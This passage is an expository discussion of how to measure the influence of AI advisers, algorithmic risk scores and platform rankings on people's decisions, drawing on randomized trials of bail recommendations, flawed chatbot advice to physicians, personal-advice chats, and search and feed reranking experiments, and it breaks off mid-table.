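Randomizing access to advice measures the combined effect of the advice and everything that comes with it. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) studied a trial at Georgia State University of a program that used an algorithm to flag students at risk of failing. After four years, students in the program averaged 0.16 grade points higher than the control group. But the program also gave them specially trained advisers, while the control group kept the standard ones. Schechtman and colleagues estimate that about two-thirds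 of the advisers' interventions plausibly drew on information the algorithm didn't have, such as a student's money troubles. The 0.16-point gain is the effect of the whole program, and the algorithm's share is unknown.

Researchers can instead give everyone advice and randomize its content. Suppose a chatbot recommends one of two job offers, A or B, and a coin decides which. Let a be the probability that a person takes A when the chatbot recommends A, and b the probability that they take A when it recommends B. The influence of the recommendation is a − b, which is the same two-direction measure that Lin and colleagues used in their election experiments. Each recommendation goes to half the people, so the share who follow it is

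F = ½a + ½(1 − b)

and rearranging gives

a − b = 2F − 1

With randomized content, researchers can calculate influence from the rate of following alone. If 75% of people take the job the coin selected, the influence is 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.50. If everyone ignores the chatbot, their choices still match the coin half the time, so the influence is 0. In ordinary use, where no coin selects the advice, a 75% rate of following is compatible with no influence.

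Advice includes reasons as well as a recommendation. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalized AI, cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues that varied how well an AI justified its moral advice. People seldom adopted the badly justified advice. Because the researchers set the quality of the reasons, the difference in adoption reflects that quality rather than what people already believed.

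Content trials don't show what people would do without advice. Researchers also can't ethically randomize whether to tell someone with chest pain to go to hospital, so trials of wrong advice tend to use invented cases or low-stakes decisions.

### Weight on advice

A third approach is to record each person's decision before and after the advice. When the decision is a number, psychologists often summarize the change as the weight on advice:

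weight on advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a homeowner expects her house to sell for £300,000. A chatbot estimates £340,000, and she raises her own estimate to £310,000. Her weight on advice is 10,000 / 40,000 = 0.25, because she moved a quarter of the way to the chatbot's estimate. A weight of 0 would mean she kept her first estimate, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted the chatbot's. The weight would be negative if she moved away from the advice and above 1 if she overshot it.

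If the chatbot had also estimated £300,000, the denominator would be zero and her weight on advice would be undefined. The chatbot could still have influenced her. For example, she might have been about to lower her estimate after talking to a neighbor, but kept it because the chatbot agreed with her. Researchers have to leave such people out of the calculation, even though theirs are the cases where agreement and influence are hardest to tell apart. Advice close to the first estimate can also produce extreme weights. If the chatbot had estimated £301,000 and she had settled on £310,000, her weight would be 10, and a few weights that large can dominate an average.

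A more serious problem is that people revise their answers even without advice. Suppose homeowners who start at £300,000 and receive no advice average £310,000 when researchers ask them again, because they have since remembered the new kitchen. Those who also start at £300,000 but see the chatbot's estimate of £340,000 average £325,000. Their weight on advice is 25,000 / 40,000, or about 0.63. But £10,000 of the change would have happened anyway, so the advice accounts for only 15,000 / 40,000, or about 0.38. A before-and-after design therefore needs a control group that answers twice without advice, as a persuasion trial does.

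Asking for a first estimate may also change how people treat the advice, since someone who has just committed to a number may want to defend it. Most people who consult a chatbot haven't written down an answer first.

Weight on advice, like a shift on a rating scale, is not a probability. But when there are only two options, someone who initially disagrees with the advice either switches (a weight of 1) or doesn't (a weight of 0), so the average weight among these people is the share who switch. The weight is again undefined for people who initially agree.

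### A judge with and without a recommendation

The best-known field trial of algorithmic advice ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, from 2017 to 2019. After an arrest, a judge there decides whether to release the person on a signature bond (a signed promise to return to court) or require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses the person's age and eight facts about their criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The PSA is much simpler than a language model, but the measurement problem is the same.

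*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that randomized a judge's access to the PSA. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and court staff calculated the PSA for all of them. The judge received a printout only if the case number was even. Nobody outside the clerk's office knew the next number, so prosecutors couldn't steer a case into either group. In the first hearings of 1,891 people, the study found that the PSA had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. The judge required cash bail in 25.2% of cases without the printout and 25.6% with it.

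*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared the judge's decisions with the PSA's recommendations, using a slightly updated version of the same data. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge hadn't seen it and 75.5% when the judge had. The difference is 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0, 95% interval roughly 1.7 to 9.5). Nearly all of the agreement would have existed without the PSA, so the 75.5% agreement rate alone would make the PSA look much more powerful than it was.

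The two findings are consistent because the PSA moved the judge's decisions in opposite directions in different cases. When the PSA recommended cash bail, the printout raised the judge's use of cash bail from 43.3% to 51.6%. When it recommended a signature bond, the printout lowered the judge's use of cash bail from 14.9% to 11.4%. These changes nearly cancel when averaged over all the cases, so M is close to zero if x is "requires cash bail" but about 0.056 if x is "does what the PSA recommends". A researcher who looks only at the overall rate of a decision can therefore miss an adviser's influence on many individual decisions.

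The same judge handled both groups of cases, so the printouts may have changed how the judge decided the cases without them. A later section discusses this possibility.

It is harder to establish whether the recommendations improved the judge's decisions. The judge can err by releasing someone who then commits a new crime, or by requiring cash bail from someone who would have committed no crime if released. Researchers can't count the second kind of error directly, because they don't see what that person would have done on a signature bond.

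Ben-Michael and colleagues showed that researchers can still compare the two groups' error rates. Random assignment makes the share of people who would commit no crime if released the same in both groups, on average. If the judge correctly releases more of these people in one group, the judge must be wrongly requiring bail from correspondingly fewer of them. The counts from Imai and colleagues' earlier analysis show how this works:

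| Share of all cases | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Released, then committed a new crime | 22.4% | 21.3% |
| Released, committed no new crime | 52.4% | 53.1% |

With the PSA, wrongful releases were 1.1 points lower and correct releases were 0.7 points higher, which implies that unnecessary bail was 0.7 points lower. The total error rate was therefore about 1.7 points lower after rounding, with a margin of error of about 7 points in either direction. In the 2025 version of their paper, Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant improvement. They describe these results as interim because researchers had not finished following up all the cases. So far, the trial provides reasonable evidence that the PSA influenced the judge, but no clear evidence that this influence made the judge's decisions more accurate.

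### Recommendations that judges mostly rejected

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial of the same tool covering 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties. Judges there made the initial decision alone from written files, without a hearing, and random assignment determined whether the file included the PSA. When the PSA recommended release without cash bail, judges who saw the recommendation followed it only 28% of the time, but judges who didn't see it released such people only about 20% of the time.

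| Recommendation | Same decision when unseen | Followed when seen | Influence (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin: signature bond | 85.1% | 88.6% | 3.4 |
| Wisconsin: cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% | 8.3 |
| Utah: release without cash bail | 20.2% | 28.1% | 7.9 |

(The last column uses unrounded figures.) The Wisconsin judge followed recommendations to release people about three times as often as the Utah judges did, yet the recommendations had more than twice as much influence in Utah. The 3.4-point estimate could be due to chance, so the exact ratio means little. Still, ranking the two by how often judges followed the advice would get the order of influence backwards.

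One reason is that Wisconsin's recommendations could change few decisions. The judge there was already releasing 85.1% of the people for whom the PSA recommended it, so M could not have exceeded 0.149. In Utah it could have reached about 0.80. If we assume that the recommendation never made a judge less willing to release someone, it changed about 23% of the decisions it could have changed in Wisconsin and about 10% in Utah. The Wisconsin judge was easier to influence by this measure, which is a better guide than M to how readily a judge changes a decision in response to the PSA. M is still the better guide to how many people are released because of it.

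Neither trial found a large effect. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on AI in judicial decisions and also concluded that decision aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions so far. But these tools give a judge a few scores and a recommendation, and a chatbot that could argue with the judge might have more influence.

### Physicians who received wrong advice

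In the bail trials, researchers had no control over what the PSA recommended. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) is the protocol for a trial designed to measure automation bias, which means relying too heavily on an automated system's output, by giving some physicians deliberately wrong advice.

According to NEJM Clinician, the trial included 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. They assessed six fictitious patients and could choose to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions containing deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, and the group assigned flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

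Because assignment was random, there is no reason to think the physicians who received wrong suggestions would have made more mistakes anyway. Their lower scores are evidence that the suggestions influenced them, and in this trial that influence made their diagnoses worse.

The physicians who never consulted ChatGPT reduce the difference between the groups. If the average difference were 10 points (an invented figure) and the flawed suggestions affected only the 70% who looked at them, the difference among those physicians would be 10 / 0.7, or about 14 points. This assumes that the same physicians would have consulted ChatGPT in either group. The 10-point figure is more useful to a hospital that wants to predict the effect of giving all its physicians a faulty chatbot, because some of them wouldn't consult it either. To estimate how strongly physicians respond to a wrong suggestion they've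 seen, a researcher would use the 14-point figure.

The trial had no group without advice, so it can't show whether wrong advice is worse than none. Suppose physicians would score 70 alone, 80 with correct suggestions and 65 with wrong ones. The two advised groups would differ by 15 points, but 10 of those would come from lacking correct suggestions and only 5 from receiving wrong ones. If physicians would score 79 alone, 14 of the 15 points would come from the wrong suggestions. The trial also can't show whether the 20-hour course helped, since all the physicians had taken it, but it does show that the course didn't fully protect them from wrong advice.

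The sample was small. The 44 physicians each assessed six patients, for a total of 264 assessments, but a physician who trusts ChatGPT on one patient will probably trust it on the next, so these amount to fewer than 264 independent observations. The physicians also knew, or could have worked out, that no real patient depended on them. With real patients, they might have checked the suggestions more carefully, or less carefully if they were busy.

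### People who asked about their own lives

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran a much larger trial of advice that people could use, described in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). In the trial, 2,302 British adults chose health, careers or relationships as a topic and answered questions about it. The researchers randomly assigned most of them to discuss a personal problem with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, and the rest to a control group that talked to the same model about their hobbies or interests. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of the participants returned and reported whether they had followed the AI's advice.

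Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% in the control group. The difference is 16 percentage points (interval 10 to 22). Luettgau and colleagues conclude that these systems "exert substantial behavioural influence".

That conclusion goes further than the comparison allows. The chatbot also gave the control group advice, about 0.4 suggestions per exchange, but it was about their hobbies. If the chatbot tells one person to update her CV and another to join a walking group, the trial compares how often people like the first say they updated their CVs with how often people like the second say they joined walking groups. To calculate M for updating a CV, researchers would need to know how many people with the same career problem would have done it without the chatbot, and neither group provides that figure. The 75.6% only sets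 an upper limit on influence. M would average 0.756 if none of the people who followed the advice would have done the same thing without it, and 0 if they had all been planning to do it anyway.

The trial also randomized whether GPT-4o had personal information about the participants, including their answers to the questions about their problem. Among participants whose chatbot had this information, 77.7% reported following its advice, compared with 73.6% of the others. This comparison looks cleaner because both groups discussed the same kinds of problem. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that the information made the advice more feasible and useful. But a chatbot that knows more about someone may also be better at suggesting what they already intend to do. In that case, personalization would raise the rate of following advice without raising the chatbot's influence.

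People were more likely to follow advice they had rated as surprising, which suggests real influence because surprising advice is less likely to match what they already planned to do. However, the researchers didn't randomize how surprising the advice was, so people who are open to new ideas may have been more willing both to call advice surprising and to follow it.

All of these figures are self-reported. A person who remembers advice to "make more time for yourself" can easily decide that they followed it. A future trial could reduce both problems by generating specific recommendations for each participant from their written answers, hiding them from half the participants, and later asking everyone whether they had done those things.

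Luettgau and colleagues measured benefit separately, using a well-being score that combined ten questionnaires. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored slightly lower than those who had talked about hobbies. By the follow-up, the two groups were indistinguishable. Personalization raised well-being at the follow-up compared with advice that lacked personal information, but not above the control group's level.

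People who said they had followed the advice reported greater improvements than those who said they hadn't. The same pattern appeared among people given advice about their hobbies, so the advice itself may not explain the difference. People who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better a few weeks later.

These results show that people can follow advice at a high rate without any detectable advantage in well-being over people who had a casual chat. The advice may still have been useful, because a pleasant conversation about hobbies may also do some good, and a better CV may not raise a well-being score within three weeks.

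### Whether following good advice means being under someone's power

Suppose a chatbot has a high M for seeing a doctor, and the visits improve people's health. Many people would object to saying that the chatbot, or the company behind it, has power over these patients, because they wanted to be well, asked a question, and acted on a sound answer. Someone who takes antibiotics on a doctor's advice seems to be making use of the doctor rather than submitting to her. It is hard to believe that following good advice is a form of subjection, since people would then lose some freedom whenever they learned something useful.

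A defender of Dahl's measure, M, can reply that it contains no term for benefit or intent. Dahl's policeman has power over the drivers whether he sends them around an accident or into a traffic jam. M also treats a judge who follows a recommendation because she fears blame the same as one who follows it because she finds it convincing.

Leaving benefit out is practical because people can agree about what advice changed while disagreeing about whether the change was good. In Wisconsin, that judgment depends on how one weighs unnecessary bail against new crimes. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared letting the judge decide alone with letting the PSA decide alone. They found the judge preferable if an unnecessary demand for cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. Below that ratio, neither was clearly preferable. If power had to be harmful, two people who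 agreed on every fact about the judge's decisions could disagree about whether the PSA had any power over the judge, just because they viewed bail differently.

This reply seems right about what M measures, and "subjection" is too strong a word for it. But the objection is a reminder that M for a single piece of good advice leaves out the scope of the adviser's power. Two people could have the same M for good advice even if one follows only good advice and the other follows bad advice just as readily. The adviser's power over the second person is wider in scope, because that person can be led to bad choices too.

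Researchers could measure this difference by randomly assigning people to receive correct advice, wrong advice or none. If correct advice changed many decisions and wrong advice changed hardly any, the objection would be strong, because people would be using the adviser for their own ends. The evidence so far suggests that people are only partly selective. In the experiment by Landes and colleagues, bad reasons made people less willing to follow advice. But the physicians who received flawed suggestions did worse despite their medical training and a course on AI, so they can't have acted only on the sound suggestions. A language model can argue fluently and plausibly for a wrong diagnosis, so checking whether the reasons sound good won't catch every error.

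A "bridge closed" road sign changes the route of almost every driver who sees it. The drivers are better off, and nobody would say the sign has power over them. But whoever can put up the sign could also do so when the bridge is open, and most of the drivers would still turn around.

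## Measuring recommendation: changing a ranking or a feed

A search engine can influence where people shop through the order of its results, without giving them advice or arguments. If it lists one shop first and another third, more people click on the first. A social media feed works in much the same way, because the platform decides which posts each user sees and in what order. Users usually can't tell what a different arrangement would have shown them.

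The control condition also differs, because a chatbot can give no response but a search engine has to show its results in some order. Even a feed that lists the newest posts first favors people who post often. Experiments on ranking therefore compare one arrangement with another, and "A does not do w" in Dahl's formula means that the platform uses a different arrangement.

M measures the effect of one act, but a platform can arrange a ranking or feed in an enormous number of ways. To know what the platform could do, we need a measure that also covers the other arrangements.

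### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed such a measure. They wanted to help competition authorities assess digital platforms, for which it is often hard to establish what the market is and who competes in it. They define a firm's performative power as

P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

where the sum runs over every person u in a population U, and |U| is the number of people. F is the set of actions the firm could take, such as ranking rules it could adopt, and f is one of them. What person u does now is z(u), and what u would do if the firm took action f is z_f(u). The function dist gives the distance between the two, for example the difference in minutes of viewing. E averages over chance in the person's behavior. Adding up the distances and dividing by |U| gives the average change that f would cause,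 and "sup" (supremum) picks the largest such average that any action in F can reach or approach.

Suppose a video site has three viewers, who each watch 30 minutes of news a day. One new ranking rule would change their viewing to 40, 30 and 20 minutes, and another would change it to 35 minutes each. The average distance from current viewing is (10 + 0 + 10) / 3 ≈ 6.7 minutes under the first rule and 5 minutes under the second. If those are the only two rules in F, the site's performative power over news viewing is the larger of the two, 6.7 minutes.

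The name comes from "performativity", the influence of a prediction on what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a platform that predicts a visitor will like a video and so displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A platform can therefore predict well either by learning what people already want or by steering them toward behavior that is easier to predict.

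A platform that only learns to predict behavior resembles Dahl's chameleon, who guessed how the Senate would vote. Hardt and colleagues proved that performative power, P, limits how much a platform can gain by also steering behavior. Let L be the most that one unit of change in behavior can add to the platform's prediction error. Steering can then reduce that error by at most 4LP compared with learning alone. If P is zero, steering gives the platform no advantage.

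### How it differs from Dahl's measure

M describes one act, while P describes the most effective act in a set. P is therefore a capacity, and a firm can have a great deal of it without ever using it.

P also measures the size of a change but not its direction. In the example, the rule that changes viewing to 40, 30 and 20 minutes leaves the average at 30, so its average treatment effect is zero, but its average distance is 6.7 minutes. P therefore doesn't show whether the firm can get people to do what it wants. A site that could only reduce news viewing would have as much performative power over it as a site that could only increase it by the same amount.

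P is undefined until someone specifies the set of actions F. Adding actions to F can never lower P, and a careless choice of F makes P meaningless. For example, if F includes shutting down the site, even the least popular site has performative power over its viewing that is at least as large as the current amount of viewing.

A model by Hardt and colleagues shows how much performative power depends on the set of actions considered. Two firms each accept people who score above some threshold, and people put in effort to reach the lower of the two. Competition pushes both firms down to the lowest threshold at which they don't lose money. Each firm then has zero performative power if the set includes only thresholds that don't lose it money. A firm willing to lose money could lower its threshold further, and people would put in less effort. A regulator who wants to know what a firm might profitably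 do should therefore use a smaller set than one worried about an owner who has political aims and can afford to lose money.

### Why one experiment gives a lower bound

Nobody can test every ranking that a search engine might use, but testing one is enough to show that P is at least a certain size. When the response is a single number, such as minutes of viewing,

|average change| ≤ average distance ≤ P

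The average change can't exceed the average distance, because increases and decreases cancel when changes are averaged but add up when distances are. P is the largest average distance over all the actions in F, so the average distance for the tested action can't exceed P. An experiment with the rule that raises everyone's viewing to 35 minutes would therefore show that P is at least 5, even if nobody had tested the more effective rule.

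An experiment can set a lower limit on P but cannot, by itself, set an upper one. A finding of no effect shows only that P is at least zero, which is true of every firm. To set an upper limit, researchers would also need some reason to believe that no untested action in F has a larger effect.

The inequality also concerns the true effect, which an experiment only estimates, so a cautious researcher would use the lower end of the confidence interval. Caution matters more when researchers test many actions and report the largest estimate, because luck probably helped make it large.

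Hardt and colleagues apply the argument to search advertising. Search engines rank ads by a score, and Narayanan and Kalyanam had compared ads whose scores put them just above or just below the cutoff for the top slot. Such ads are nearly equal in other respects, so the comparison works somewhat like random assignment. Moving from slot 2 to slot 1 added 0.0048 clicks per showing, an increase of about 21% over the slot 2 average of 0.0233.

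To derive a lower bound on P from this, Hardt and colleagues imagine a ranking that swaps the top two ads in every search. If that ranking is in F, and if the ads one person sees don't affect what another person clicks on, then P is at least 0.0048. They conclude that the firm has a substantial ability to shape which ads people click on. For an advertiser, 21% more visitors is substantial, although the swap changes the outcome of only about one showing in 200. The estimate comes from ads with nearly tied scores, so swapping a very relevant ad with an irrelevant one could have a different effect.

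The bound is low partly because swapping neighboring ads is a small change. If F also included removing the ad in slot 2, which would eliminate all its clicks, P would be at least 0.0233.

### Whether random variation counts as power

People don't behave identically from one day to the next, and a measure of power shouldn't credit a firm with that variation. The definition of P can do so if researchers apply it carelessly. Suppose everyone clicks on the top search result with probability 0.43, whatever the search engine does. Let z(u) be 1 if person u clicks and 0 otherwise. If z(u) and z_f(u) are separate draws, like two coin tosses, they differ with probability

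2 × 0.43 × 0.57 ≈ 0.49

so P would be 0.49 for a search engine with no influence at all. If the same chance events determined both outcomes, they would always match and P would be 0. The general definition doesn't specify which of these to assume, and no experiment can settle it, because nobody observes the same person's click under both rankings.

Defining z(u) as the probability of a click solves this problem. Hardt and colleagues do this in the advertising case, where z(u) lists each ad's probability of getting a click from person u. The distance is then |0.43 − 0.43| = 0, as it should be. Dahl's M avoids the problem because it is the difference between two probabilities. The lower bound avoids it too, since random variation affects both groups alike and averages out when researchers compare them.

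### Rearranging search results

The best direct evidence on search comes from Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, in *An engine not a camera*. They recruited 85 people to install a browser extension and use the web as usual between September 2023 and January 2024. Whenever a participant searched on Google or Bing, the extension hid the page for about 40 milliseconds while it randomly chose either the original arrangement or a modified one. It saved the choice so that repeating a search wouldn't reveal a different order. The cleaned data contained 45,625 clicks, almost 99% of them on Google.

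| Change | Result that moved down | Change in its click probability | Share of its clicks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: swap first and second | First | −0.19 | 44% |
| Google: swap first and third | First | −0.27 | 63% |
| Google: swap second and third | Second | −0.06 | 39% |
| Bing: swap first and second | First | −0.26 | 53% |

Google's top result received a click 43% of the time when it stayed in place and 24% of the time when it moved to second place. The means here is listing the result first instead of second, so M for clicking on that result is 0.43 − 0.24 = 0.19. The Bing estimate is much less certain because it is based on about 500 clicks.

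On average, the result that the extension put first got the most clicks, even when Google had ranked it third. But Google's own top result got more clicks in first place than the other results did when they were moved there. People evidently click on the top result partly because it's at the top and partly because it suits them, so the 43% combines influence with agreement, as the rate of following advice does. Swapping the results at random separates influence from agreement.

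Mendler-Dünner and colleagues designed the experiment with a real case in mind. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for demoting rival price-comparison services in its search results while displaying its own in prominent boxes. The extension couldn't add such boxes, but it could hide them. For searches where Google showed a shopping box, the researchers compared two versions of the results page. One hid the ads and boxes, while the other kept them and moved Google's top result to second place. That result got 66% fewer clicks in the second version than in the first.

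They then work out what a loss of this size could mean for a rival. Suppose 80% of the visitors that other sites send to the rival come from Google, and 70% of those arrive when the rival is one of the top two results. If the average loss in those two positions is 0.8 × 66%, or about 53%, Google can redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of all those referred visitors. This is only an illustration, but it shows that control over clicks on a results page gives power over a business only to the extent that the business depends on that page.

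The participants were people the researchers had contacted personally, so they may not be typical. More importantly, the effect might not last if a search engine ranked results this way all the time. People probably click on the top result because it has usually been a good one. An earlier experiment on Bing, part of the Commission's case, had to stop after a week because users were sensitive to the worse results. If a search engine kept promoting bad results, people might gradually learn to look further down. Websites might also adapt to the new ranking, as discussed in a later section.

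### Moving hostile posts up and down

Attitudes are a less direct response to a ranking than clicks are. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that used a browser extension to rerank the X feeds of 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024. A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. Posts that expressed at least four of them counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of the average feed.

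The researchers ran two experiments side by side, each with a control group whose feeds stayed the same. After three days without changes, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feeds of one treatment group and inserted extra ones into the feeds of the other for a week. Participants rated how warmly they felt toward the other party, from 0 to 100 degrees, before and after the experiment.

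Moving hostile posts down reduced people's exposure to them by 91.2% and made people 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party (interval 0.15 to 4.06). Inserting extra hostile posts raised exposure by 23.1% and made people 2.48 degrees colder (interval 0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals come close to zero, but the effects have opposite signs, as one would expect if the posts caused them, and surveys inside the feed showed the same pattern. When asked whether the extension had affected their experience of X, 74% of participants said they had noticed nothing. This makes it less likely that people were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, which is a greater worry in trials where a chatbot argues openly.

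Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift with roughly three years of growth in American partisan hostility. The comparison conveys the shift's size, but a warmer survey answer the day after a one-week experiment may not last as long as a change that built up over three years. The effects on anger and sadness, for example, appeared in surveys during the experiment but not in the one afterward.

The extension reranked the feed without X's involvement, so the experiment measures something X could do, whether or not it ever has. X could probably do more. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) explains that a browser extension normally works with the posts a platform has already chosen for a user, whereas the platform can draw on all the posts it has available.

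It is less clear whether X could do this without reducing engagement. The experiment found no significant effect on how often people visited, reposted or liked posts, and Piccardi and colleagues infer that any such effect would be small. But the repost rate was 1.07% in the group that saw extra hostile posts and 0.52% in its control group. Because the experiment couldn't distinguish even this twofold difference from chance, it isn't good evidence that the effect is small.

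### Switching a feed algorithm off, and on

The largest feed experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Academics working with Meta replaced the usual algorithm with a chronological feed for some consenting users. According to IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary from an institute at George Washington University, these users spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil content on Facebook. The researchers detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes. Grossmann (2023), in *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, adds that companion studies that reduced reshared posts or posts from politically like-minded sources also found no change in attitudes.

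The dispute over this study concerns what its control group saw. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that after the election Meta made temporary emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm to limit false claims of voter fraud. For part of the study, the algorithmic feed therefore limited misinformation more than usual, which would have made the chronological feed look worse by comparison. The original researchers published a reply alongside the critique. UCD, the Dublin university where one of the critics works, notes that Meta also funded the study and supplied 12 of its co-authors, though according to the study Meta had no right to approve it before publication.

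The criticism seems strongest against the findings on exposure to untrustworthy content. It weakens the null result on attitudes less directly, because nobody knows whether Facebook's ordinary algorithm would have changed attitudes either. The criticism also counts as evidence of capacity. If the emergency measures reduced misinformation, as Bagchi and colleagues argue, then Meta's set F includes an action that changed what people saw. An experiment that only switches the algorithm off doesn't test that action.

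*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) shows another problem with inferring an algorithm's influence from switching it off. The researchers worked without X's cooperation. In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed, and the researchers paid American users to spend about seven weeks on one of the two, assigned at random. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so the study contains one experiment on switching the algorithm off and another on switching it on.

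| Response | Switching on (95% interval) | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) | +0.2 |
| Uses X no less than before | +5.2 (0.7 to 9.7) | −1.6 |

(All figures are in percentage points.) Switching off had no statistically significant effects. For people who had been on the chronological feed, M for finding the investigations unacceptable is 0.055. These estimates compare participants by assigned feed, although roughly one in seven reported not sticking to it. Neither switch detectably changed which party people identified with or how hostile they were toward the other side.

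A significant effect next to a non-significant one doesn't prove that the two differ. The better comparison uses an index that combines all the questions on policy and current events. Switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. If switching it off had reversed this, people would have moved 0.12 the other way, but they moved 0.02 in the conservative direction. The gap from a full reversal is about 0.14, with a margin of error of roughly 0.10 calculated from the reported P-values, so the asymmetry is unlikely to be due to chance.

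Gauthier and colleagues attribute the effect to the accounts people follow. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, and the algorithmic feed also had more posts from political activists. Participants who switched to the algorithm began following more conservative activists. On a chronological feed, they would have seen about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than participants who had stayed on one. Turning off the algorithm doesn't undo this, because a chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person already follows.

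Another possible explanation is that users who had chosen the chronological feed before the study respond differently to what they see. Reweighting the two groups to match on age, education and other recorded traits didn't remove the asymmetry, but the groups may also differ in unrecorded traits, such as a desire for control.

If the explanation based on followed accounts is right, performative power depends on a platform's history. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's basic model has no memory, so a given ranking rule always leads to the same behavior. On X, people's behavior under the chronological feed apparently depended on whether they had used the algorithm first. Switching the algorithm off for people who were using it gives a lower bound close to zero, while switching it on for users of the chronological feed gives about 0.055 for views on the Trump investigations. Anyone who reports such a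 bound needs to state the starting point as well as the set of actions.

### Clicks, exposure and attitudes

A platform controls nearly everything in its feed, so changing the ranking can have very large effects on exposure. It has less control over clicks, since people can scroll past the top items, but swapping two search results still moved almost half of the first one's clicks. Effects on attitudes are much smaller. Removing over nine-tenths of the hostile posts people would have seen on X changed their feelings toward the other party by about 2 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Those feelings presumably come mostly from elsewhere, including years of earlier posts.

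Large effects on clicks are therefore poor evidence of large effects on beliefs. They still matter when the click is the goal, as it is for a shop that needs visitors. Small effects on attitudes can matter too, because a ranking reaches people every day and doesn't require a 15-minute conversation. But experiments lasting a week or seven weeks can't show whether small effects accumulate.

The same limits apply to null results. When the X algorithm was switched off, the share of people who found the Trump investigations unacceptable fell by 1.0 percentage point, and the reported P-value implies an interval from a fall of about 3.6 points to a rise of about 1.6. This rules out an average fall of 5 points among these users within seven weeks, but not a fall of 3, which would be large enough to matter in a close election if votes shifted by a similar amount.

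A null result also doesn't rule out slower changes. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that political identities may take much longer to shift than the several weeks an experiment lasts. A null average could also hide opposite effects on different people. And because these experiments change few feeds at a time, the supply of posts stays roughly the same, whereas it might change if a platform altered everyone's feed.

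Even a precise null result for one action doesn't show that other actions have no effect. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching between X's two feeds for seven weeks had no detectable effect on hostility between the parties. Piccardi and colleagues changed that hostility on the same platform in one week by moving a particular kind of post. The studies took place a year apart and measured hostility somewhat differently, but they don't contradict each other. The seven-week study tested only the choice between two feeds, so it doesn't show that X's ranking has no power over how Americans feel about the other party.

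## From the average effect to the people behind it

An average effect doesn't show how many people an AI system influenced. In the earlier petition example, 40% of people signed after talking with a chatbot and 30% signed without talking with it. The chatbot may have persuaded one person in ten to sign and left everyone else's decision unchanged. But the percentages would be the same if it had persuaded four people in ten to sign and dissuaded the three in ten who would otherwise have signed.

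### Four types of respondent

For a yes-or-no response, every person belongs to one of four types:

| Type | Signs without the chatbot | Signs with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Moved toward signing | No | Yes |
| Moved away from signing | Yes | No |
| Signs regardless | Yes | Yes |
| Never signs | No | No |

Let p1 be the share who sign with the chatbot and p0 the share who sign without it. With the chatbot, the signers are the people it moves toward signing plus those who sign regardless. Without it, they are the people it would have moved away plus those who sign regardless. Subtracting removes the people who sign regardless, so

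p1 − p0 = share moved toward − share moved away

The average effect is therefore a net figure, unlike performative power, which averages the size of each person's change and ignores its direction.

Researchers can't count the types, because they see each person either with the chatbot or without it. They can still work out limits. Everyone in the moved-toward group signs after talking with the chatbot, so the group can't be larger than p1. Nobody in it signs otherwise, so it can't be larger than 1 − p0 either. And since the share moved away can't be negative, the share moved toward is at least p1 − p0. Together,

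max(0, p1 − p0) ≤ share moved toward ≤ min(p1, 1 − p0)

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derived these limits and proved that no tighter ones follow from the two rates alone. Their term for the share of people moved toward the response is the "probability of necessity and sufficiency", because for these people the action is both necessary and sufficient for it.

With p0 = 0.30 and p1 = 0.40, the share moved toward signing lies between 10% and 40%:

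| Type | Fewest people moved | Most people moved |
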